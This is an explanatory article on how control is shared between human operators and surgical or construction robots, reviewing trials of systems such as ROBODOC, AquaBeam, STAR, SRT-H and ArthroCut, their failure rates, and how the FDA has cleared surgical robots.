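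When the surgeon holds still, her command is zero, but the mixture, unlike a fixture, still moves the blade at a fraction of the speed the computer commands. Unless she has to keep a pedal or button pressed for anything to move, she is no longer strictly in the loop.

Chen and colleagues used this formula in their construction robot but avoided most of the guessing. They fixed the shares in advance for each stage of a task, so the robot changes them only at a defined point, such as when the drill makes steady contact with the wall. An operator who disagrees squeezes a grip button, and her command then replaces the mixture. This seems a better way to handle conflicting commands than a more sophisticated average, because an operator who has spotted a danger should be able to override the computer.

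### Choosing an action and letting the machine perform it

In the third arrangement, the surgeon marks the start and end of the cut on the screen and sets its depth. The computer displays the path, she approves it, and the robot makes the cut while she watches with a foot on the stop pedal.

This is supervisory control, which Sheridan and Ferrell developed at MIT in the 1960s for remote work in space. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The surgeon in the example spends most of her effort on planning and instructing. The other three tasks are just as important, but people find it hard to stay alert while monitoring. At 4 mm a second, the cut takes ten seconds. If the tissue slips and the blade drifts towards the vessel at 2 mm a second, she has one second to notice and stop the blade.

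A surgeon gives up more control when she selects a larger action for the machine to perform. If she approves one stitch at a time, she can change her mind after each one, but she saves little attention. The endoscopic assistant that Wang and colleagues propose would give the computer an intermediate amount of control. The surgeon would command the forceps to hold a flap of tissue taut, and the computer would work out which way to pull and adjust the direction as the tissue stretched. Wang and colleagues haven't tested this in an experiment, and they note that it is still difficult to make such software respond within a second.

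Laboratory studies of simpler assistants have had good results. Colan and colleagues summarise several:

- A robot that took over part of the needle handling, triggered by the surgeon's force and rotation, cut stitching time by 20%. The phase of grasping and pulling the needle became 60% shorter.
- A camera that moved itself according to the stage of the task cut the time for a pick-and-place exercise by about a quarter, and its ten users reported less workload.
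- In a computer simulation, people controlled the grippers while software controlled the cautery tool, which burns through tissue. These teams completed every task and had fewer collisions. People rated controlling the cautery tool as twice as demanding as controlling a gripper, so the software had taken over the harder job.

None of the 32 studies in the review was done on patients. About 62% used artificial models, and the rest used simulations or tissue outside the body. Bleeding and breathing, which make surgery hard to automate, were mostly missing from these tests.

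### The construction robot in numbers

Chen's experiment is more informative than most because it compared three forms of control on the same tasks. Ten novices each attempted every task ten times by steering the two-armed robot themselves and ten times with its help. With help, the operator chose the target and brought the tool near it, and the robot then aligned it precisely and, in the drilling task, did the drilling. The robot also did each task 100 times alone.

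| Task | Measure | Operator alone | Operator with robot | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | Success | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| | Mean time | 92.5 s | 38.7 s | 15.0 s |
| | Position error | 36.4 mm | 23.3 mm | 15.0 mm |
| Placing a bracket | Success | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| | Mean time | 198.6 s | 74.3 s | 41.2 s |
| | Position error | 18.6 mm | 3.1 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Driving a screw | Success | 3% | 68% | 93% |
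| | Mean time | 231.4 s | 109.6 s | 58.4 s |

The times and errors cover successful attempts only, so the operators' mean time for driving a screw comes from three attempts. The researchers measured workload only for drilling, where it fell from 61.7 to 32.9 on a 100-point scale when the robot helped.

The results for operators working alone are weak evidence of how well skilled teleoperation works. The operators had 20 minutes to get used to the headset and three practice runs per task, and the bracket and screw tasks required them to flip the arm round to reach the far side of a concrete plate. A trained operator would presumably manage more than 3%.

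The researchers then made drilling harder. With a quarter of the target hidden, the robot alone still did better than the assisted operator (91% against 81%). With half hidden, the robot alone fell to 56% and the assisted operator only to 77%. With three quarters hidden, the figures were 33% and 73%. With other objects moving in the workspace, they were 42% and 74%.

The better arrangement for a real site therefore depends on how often the view is bad. If every hole is either clear or three-quarters hidden, the robot alone succeeds more often overall until about 26% of the holes are three-quarters hidden. However, the assisted operators could replan and try again, which the automatic program could not. Some of their advantage may have come from second attempts rather than human judgement, and a program that checked its own work might match part of it.

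Another part of the study suggests that which steps the person does matters more than how many. When operators did three of the five drilling steps, including the fine alignment, they succeeded 72% of the time and the holes were tilted by 12.2 degrees on average. In the main experiment they also did three steps, but withdrew the drill instead of aligning it. They succeeded 82% of the time, with a tilt of 2.2 degrees. Operators in the main experiment also had more freedom to recover from mistakes, which may explain some of the difference in success but is unlikely to explain the ten-degree difference in tilt.

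The robot was not nearly accurate enough for surgery. Its cameras located targets with an average error of 12.4 mm, which probably accounts for much of the error in its drilling. The emergency stop took about 120 ms to act, during which the tool could travel nearly 10 mm at 80 mm a second, the speed limit for work in contact with the wall.

### Augmented dexterity

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gary Guthart have argued for using the third arrangement, which they call "augmented dexterity", in surgery. In their 2024 *Science Robotics* article of that title, they propose having a robot perform subtasks such as stitching while a surgeon supervises closely, ready to take over at any moment. They hope this will bring good surgeons closer to the level of the best.

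Guthart was chief executive of Intuitive at the time and had earlier worked on SRI's telepresence system. Few people know more about what these machines can do, but his company sells robots to hospitals that employ surgeons, and augmented dexterity gives those surgeons a better robot without replacing them. His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence on the weakest point, whether a surgeon who has been watching can take over immediately.

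In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected to scales like Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels because they imply that every gain in automation is a loss of human control. He put automation and human control on separate axes. A piano has little automation and a great deal of human control, and an airbag has the reverse. A modern digital camera has plenty of both, since it sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. He thought designers should usually aim for that combination.

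Surgical robots give some support to this view. A console that scales movements and filters tremor does a good deal of computing without taking away any control the surgeon wants to keep. Shneiderman's claim is less convincing for a single movement, because the two shares in the mixing formula always add up to one, so giving the computer more control leaves the surgeon with less. Over a whole operation, high automation and high control can coexist because they apply to different things. The surgeon can control where to cut, how deep and when to stop, while the computer controls the path of the blade between those decisions.

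### Who has the last word

Dividing control between the operator and the computer works only if everyone knows what each one controls. When the computer's share changes between stages, an operator who misses the change can make a mode error, such as pushing harder when she should let go. A clear signal at each change would help, and so would a single action that always gives her full control.

Full control is harder to define when there are fixtures. The force limits on Chen's robot override the operator, which is sensible for a drill. But a surgeon who finds that a tumour crosses a hard limit needs a way past it, and the hospital has to decide beforehand whether she can remove the limit with a pedal or must stop and redraw the plan. A pedal lets her act at once, but she could also press it by accident and lose the protection. Redrawing the plan avoids that risk but takes time, which may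 endanger a bleeding patient.

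## Autonomous surgical robots and their record

Before the Acrobot, engineers at Imperial College London built the Probot, which did the cutting itself when removing tissue from enlarged prostates. In 1991 it probably became the first robot to cut tissue from a patient under computer control. An ultrasound probe measured the gland, and the surgeon marked how much to remove. The computer then drove a cutter through that volume while the surgeon watched with a stop button at hand. A metal frame confined the cutter to a cone-shaped space, which limited the harm a software fault could do.

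ROBODOC, first used on a patient in California in 1992, milled a cavity in the thigh bone for the stem of an artificial hip. Surgeons put metal pins in the bone before a CT scan and planned the cavity on the scan. In the operating room they clamped the bone to the robot, which located the bone by touching the pins.

Bone is rigid, so once the robot has located the pins, it can calculate the position of every other point in the bone, and the clamp holds the bone in place. Cutting one part of the cavity doesn't move the rest, so the plan can stay fixed. The prostate is softer, but the surrounding tissue holds it fairly still, and Probot worked from the middle outwards.

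Laser eye surgery meets the same conditions. *Surgery 4.0* describes how the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Some dental robots drill the jaw for an implant in much the same way. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, the most autonomous ones also move into the mouth by themselves. Computer-controlled machines have therefore been cutting patients under supervision for decades, where the tissue stays still and the plan doesn't have to change.

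### Accurate bone cutting and dislocated hips

In a randomised trial of ROBODOC, a German team assigned 74 patients to the robot and 80 to surgeons working by hand (Honl et al., 2003, *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement*).

| | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Robot abandoned during the operation | 13 of 74 (18%) | Not applicable |
| Mean difference in leg length afterwards | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
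| Mean operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Hip dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Second operation for repeated dislocation or a severe limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | None |

As its designers had promised, the robot left legs more nearly equal in length and set the implant straighter in the bone. But dislocations were almost five times as common. Surgeons found that every patient they reoperated on had a torn tendon at a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues attributed the dislocations to muscle damage. The robot's plan described the bone but not the muscle beside it, so the robot could injure the patient even while following the plan almost perfectly.

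The dislocation figures leave out the 13 patients whose surgeons abandoned the robot. This weakens the comparison, because the remaining robot patients were no longer a random selection. But even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate in the robot group would be 11 in 74, or 15%, still about four times the rate for surgery by hand. Two years after surgery, the groups no longer differed in their scores for pain and movement.

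The AquaBeam, a later prostate robot, did better. It removes tissue with a jet of water, which a computer steers using a map the surgeon has drawn on an ultrasound image. *WATER* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018), a randomised trial of 181 men, compared it with the standard operation, in which a surgeon shaves the gland with an electrically heated loop. Symptoms improved about equally in both groups. The trial counted certain kinds of complication, including lasting sexual side effects. By three months after surgery, 26% of the AquaBeam group had had at least one, compared with 42% of the other group.

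This trial is among the best evidence that a computer can remove soft tissue from patients at least as safely as a surgeon, but the computer and the surgeons used different tools. The computer controlled a water jet, which produces no heat, and that may explain the difference in safety better than the computer control does.

### STAR and the moving bowel

Sewing is harder than milling because each stitch pulls the tissue and changes where the next one should go. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, was built to join two cut ends of intestine, one of the more demanding cases. A gap between stitches can leak bowel contents into the abdomen, which can kill the patient.

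People first put small fluorescent markers on the bowel. A near-infrared camera picked out the markers, and a second camera measured the tissue's shape in three dimensions, so the computer could follow the edges as they moved. As *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains, STAR's software combined this model of the tissue with a hand-written sequence of steps. In the 2022 version the robot worked roughly as follows:

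1. The computer calculated where the stitches should go and offered the operator a choice of plans.
2. The operator chose one and approved it.
3. The robot placed each stitch when the animal's breathing paused and the tissue was nearly still.
4. If the tissue had moved too far from where the plan assumed, the computer proposed a new plan and the operator approved that.

Shademan and colleagues tested the first version in 2016 during open surgery on four live pigs. In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues repeated the test with keyhole surgery on four more pigs and followed them for a week. In both studies the robot spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did, whether they worked by hand or through a surgical robot. People still had to correct the placement of some stitches, and the 2016 machine was several times slower than a surgeon sewing by hand.

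*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* concludes that such experiments changed the question from whether autonomy is useful to where it is safe. That seems fair for the sewing itself. The experiments showed that the stitches were even, but eight pigs were too few to show that leaks were rarer. People had also exposed and marked the bowel beforehand, which Courthouse News compares to giving a self-driving car a carefully mapped route.

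*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes another version of STAR, in which the computer's share of control rose and fell with its confidence in its estimates.

### Learning from the surgeon's console

STAR's engineers had to write rules for sewing bowel. A newer method, imitation learning, replaces most of the rules with recordings of people doing the task. Each recording pairs what the cameras showed at a given moment with how the operator then moved the arms. Training adjusts a model (a program with millions of adjustable numbers) to reduce

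*error = average of (predicted movement − operator's movement)²*

The recordings are easy to make at a surgical console because the machine already measures every movement of the operator's hands to copy it, whereas operating with a handheld scalpel leaves no such record. Imitation learning confirms Minsky's prediction that advances in telepresence would also be advances in robotics. It goes a little further, because the computer uses the record of the operator's skill as well as the robot's arms.

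Small errors are a problem for this method because a slip can leave the arm somewhere no operator ever put it, where the recordings are a poor guide to the next movement. If the model has a 1% chance of a slip at each movement and never recovers, its chance of getting through 100 movements is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it recovers from nine slips in ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Teaching recovery can therefore help more than making the model slightly more accurate.

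*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Johns Hopkins and Stanford that carries out part of a gallbladder removal on a da Vinci robot. Every three seconds, a planning model takes in the latest endoscope images and produces an instruction in plain English, such as to grab the gallbladder or put the second clip on the left tube. It also predicts whether the arm has gone wrong, and if so it issues a correction instead, such as to move the right arm further to the right. A second model turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

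The researchers staged failures to get examples of recovery. The operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then corrected the error. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), reports a total of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* puts the total at roughly 16,000 sequences from 34 gallbladders, recorded in around 17 hours.

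### Eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that had already been removed from pigs and that it had not been trained on. The robot had to grasp each gallbladder, clip the two tubes connected to it and cut between the clips, a 17-step procedure. It completed the procedure on all eight without anyone correcting its movements.

ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports that the robot corrected itself six times per gallbladder on average. In one case the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one.

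The headline overstates what the robot did, since clipping and cutting are only part of the operation. In a patient, a surgeon first has to separate the tubes from the surrounding tissue and identify each one, because the worst injuries come from cutting the wrong one. The robot also paused while people loaded the clips and changed the tools.

In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon and took a shorter path, but it was about 41% slower. The instruments had been altered to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore covers only movement and cannot show whose clips would hold better.

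After eight successes in eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, by the same reasoning that applies to small telesurgery trials. Even rare failures add up over 17 steps. A robot that fails at one step in 100 would complete all 17 only 84% of the time, but it would still have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding on all eight gallbladders. To succeed on 99% of gallbladders, it could fail at no more than about one step in 1,700.

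The planner predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time and the need for a correction 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. It could still succeed because it could choose again three seconds later. Another attempt can fix a missed grasp but cannot undo a cut, so a high rate of recovery on grasping and aiming is little evidence of safety at the two or three moments when the scissors close.

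### What the recordings leave out

Demonstrations mostly show operations that are going well. If a dangerous bleed happens in one operation in 1,000, there is about a 3% chance of finding one in 34 recordings, and collecting 100 examples would take around 100,000 operations. Hospitals do enough robot-assisted surgery for that, but the recordings of emergencies are likely to be the least useful, because a surgeon who faces a serious bleed may leave the console and open the patient, and the robot then doesn't record how she treats the bleed.

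Researchers can stage a missed grasp thousands of times on removed tissue. Examples of how to respond to a torn artery would have to come from animals or simulators, since researchers can't tear a patient's artery to train a model. Examples of Minsky's unforeseen breakdowns are even harder to get, because researchers can only record what has already happened.

The cameras also miss some information. The second SRT-H model worked from images and instructions, without measuring force. A model trained on recordings of surgeons may learn some of their skill at judging force by eye, but it will also learn their misjudgements.

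### Bone cutting by a learned model

*ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to knee replacement. The researchers retrained a general-purpose model that handles text and pictures, using existing recordings of 21 operations made by a hospital robot that follows a stored plan. The recordings included 23,205 pairs of colour and depth images, the tracked positions of the bones and the robot's movement commands. Given the scan and the live data, the model writes short commands to move, align or cut. Separate rules block commands that make no sense, such as cutting before aligning the saw.

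They tested it seven times on artificial knees, with six cuts in each run. Four of the cuts succeeded every time, and two succeeded in four of the seven runs, for an average success rate of 86%. The paper's text and results table differ on which two sometimes failed. The table lists the cut across the top of the shin bone and one of the small angled cuts on the thigh bone, and a visible gap under the shin implant supports the table's version.

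The 86% success rate is an average over individual cuts, but a patient needs all six to be good. If two of the cuts each failed in three runs, between one and four of the seven knees had a full set of good cuts. The stated criterion for success is also lenient. It allows an average deviation of 1.5 mm over the six surfaces, so a knee with five cuts that are 1 mm off and one that is 4 mm off would pass.

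The researchers also tested the model with parts of the system removed. Without either the scan or the live tracking in the form they had designed, it succeeded 5% of the time. Adding the scan alone raised this to 12%, while adding the live tracking alone raised it to 68%. Live data on the positions of the bone and saw evidently helps such a model more than a detailed map made beforehand.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with five other learned models, all of which did much worse. They did not compare it with the program that hospital robots already use to follow a plan, which is the obvious alternative for rigid bone. A learned model should have the advantage when the operation departs from the plan, but the experiments did little to test this because the artificial knees had no blood or soft tissue.

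### From removed tissue to living bodies

Learned systems have come closest to real surgery in tasks that don't involve cutting. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that controlled the surgeon's view throughout complete soft-tissue operations on living bodies. The software had to recognise the stage of the operation and what the surgeon was doing, then move the camera to suit. Workload was lower than with a human assistant, and the view was consistently better. A poor view hinders the surgeon and is sometimes dangerous, but the surgeon can see the problem at once and stop.

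*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested several learned models on "suture following", a modest job in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon sews. It concluded that this kind of help is feasible and worth pursuing.

*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in people. This doesn't contradict the long use of ROBODOC and laser eye surgery, because those machines follow a plan that a person can inspect, while SRT-H generates its movements during the operation.

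### What autonomy could offer

The best-supported advantage of autonomous surgical robots is consistency. STAR stitched more evenly than experts, and a computer doesn't get tired. One of the researchers behind SRT-H told Courthouse News that a patient operated on at six o'clock should get as good an operation as anyone else, and that the team had no wish to replace surgeons. But a robot can also repeat mistakes consistently. While a surgeon's bad habit harms her own patients, a fault in a model could harm patients in every hospital that has installed the same version.

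The shortage of surgeons is a weaker argument for autonomous robots than it sounds. With fewer trained surgeons and more patients, a robot that makes each operation quicker or less tiring would help, although SRT-H is not yet quicker. But in a town with no surgeon, somebody would still have to open the patient, place the instruments, load the clips and take over if the robot failed, so an autonomous robot would need much the same local surgeon that the telesurgery guidelines require.

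Autonomous robots also avoid the delays and failures of a network, but the computer beside the patient adds delays of its own. ArthroCut's model took an average of 302 ms to produce each command, about six times the longest mean network delay in the Chinese telesurgery trial. SRT-H's planner updated its instruction every three seconds, so a vessel that tore just after an update could bleed for almost three seconds before the planner responded. Faster computers will shorten these delays, but not the part of the network delay that comes from the distance to a remote surgeon.

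### Blood, odd anatomy and unchecked behaviour

Bleeding is the hardest problem for an autonomous surgical robot because blood hides the tissue, conditions change within seconds, and a slow response can harm the patient. Wang and colleagues write that a robot would have to find the source through blood or smoke, steady the tissue with one instrument and seal the vessel with another.

Kim's team poured red dye over a removed gallbladder, and SRT-H still performed well although it had not seen this during training. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that some models trained by trial and error in simulators also work when blood is present. One robotic assistant that Colan and colleagues reviewed detected and suctioned blood by itself on an artificial model, which lowered the surgeon's workload. These results suggest that the colour of blood need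 not disrupt a robot's performance. However, dye doesn't spurt or refill the space after suction, and tests on a removed gallbladder carry no risk of fatal bleeding.

Unusual anatomy is a less obvious danger. SRT-H's steps refer to a left tube and a right tube, but some patients have a second artery to the gallbladder. A surgeon who finds a third tube stops to identify it. Nobody has reported what SRT-H would do, and the tests on eight pig gallbladders couldn't have shown this because their anatomy was ordinary.

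A surgeon can check ROBODOC's whole path before the cutter starts, but a learned model's path doesn't exist until the model produces it, and it may depend on details of the image that no one thought to test. SRT-H's planner gives its instructions in English, so a surgeon can see part of the process and correct planning errors by speaking. But the second model can still make the wrong movement when the instruction is right. In the tests, it steered towards both tubes when the planner had called for a clip on the left one.

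Rules outside the model seem a better safeguard against this. ArthroCut's rules stop it from cutting before it has aligned the saw, whatever the model outputs, and engineers can test a rule like that exhaustively. A similar rule could keep a surgical robot's scissors from closing until the surgeon has confirmed the tube. These rules depend on accurate tracking, however, and Lu and colleagues warn that ArthroCut is sensitive to sensors that drift or lose track of a marker.

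### What regulators have cleared

Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in FDA records up to December 2023, and seven of them went beyond Level 1 on the researchers' scale.

| Robot | What the computer does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance | Moves the camera automatically and points out structures | 2 |
| CorPath GRX | Makes some set movements of a catheter or wire | 2 |
| AquaBeam | Removes prostate tissue along the surgeon's map | 2 |
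| TMINI | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movement in knee surgery | 2 |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide | 3 |
| TSolution One | Designs a plan and mills the bone | 3 |
| ARTAS iX | Tracks hair follicles and lines up the tool to harvest them | 3 |

None of the seven robots stitches tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes the Level 3 group as able to stitch or handle tissue autonomously, but the three robots in it take biopsies, mill bone and harvest hair. Autonomy had advanced furthest in guiding needles and in work on bone and the scalp, all of which are more predictable than work on the bowel. A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, still classifies most commercial systems as Level 0.

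Very little of this autonomy came from machine learning. Only two of the 49 robots were described in their FDA submissions as using machine-learning software, which helped with tasks such as aligning the scan with the patient, steering the camera and measuring distances. Companies advertised artificial intelligence in three others, including the ARTAS, but the FDA's summaries didn't mention it.

The FDA has treated all 49 of these machines as moderate-risk devices. It cleared 44 as equivalent to something already on sale. The other five, including the AquaBeam, had no predecessor and went through a separate risk review called De Novo, after which each can serve as the predecessor for later devices. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device differs a little from the one before, and the last is far more complex than anything the regulator examined at the start.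 A camera that follows the instruments could, through a series of small changes, become the predecessor of a robot that moves them.

The present arrangement relies on the surgeon to review what the robot proposes and decide whether it should go ahead. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous machines, and the safeguard is weak if surgeons who mostly watch are slow to step in. Some experts expect robots at Levels 4 and 5 to count as high-risk devices, which need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. That would take longer and cost more, and small companies might give up. These drawbacks seem justified for a robot that chooses its own movements inside a patient.

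Approval should depend on evidence that nobody has yet produced for a learned robot:

- **Hard cases on purpose:** trials on live animals with bleeding, extra vessels and scarred tissue, and a count of how often the robot stopped when it should have.
- **Every intervention:** a record of each time a person corrected the robot, loaded a tool or took over, so that "autonomous" means the same thing in each study.
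- **A direct comparison:** patients randomly assigned to the computer or to a surgeon using the same robot and instruments, which would avoid the uncertainty that the water jet left in the AquaBeam trial.
- **A fixed version:** the same software throughout, with new tests when the manufacturer retrains it.
- **Outcomes beyond accuracy:** in the ROBODOC trial, measurements of the bone alone would have missed the dislocations.

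Even a large trial can be too small to detect an increase in rare, serious injuries. If surgeons injure the main bile duct in three gallbladder operations in 1,000, researchers would need roughly 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot had doubled the rate. A regulator could ask for a smaller trial first and then require hospitals to report every operation to a registry. It would have the authority to withdraw the robot if injuries rose. Patients offered robotic surgery after the trial would need to know, before agreeing to it, that the trial had been too small to measure this risk.
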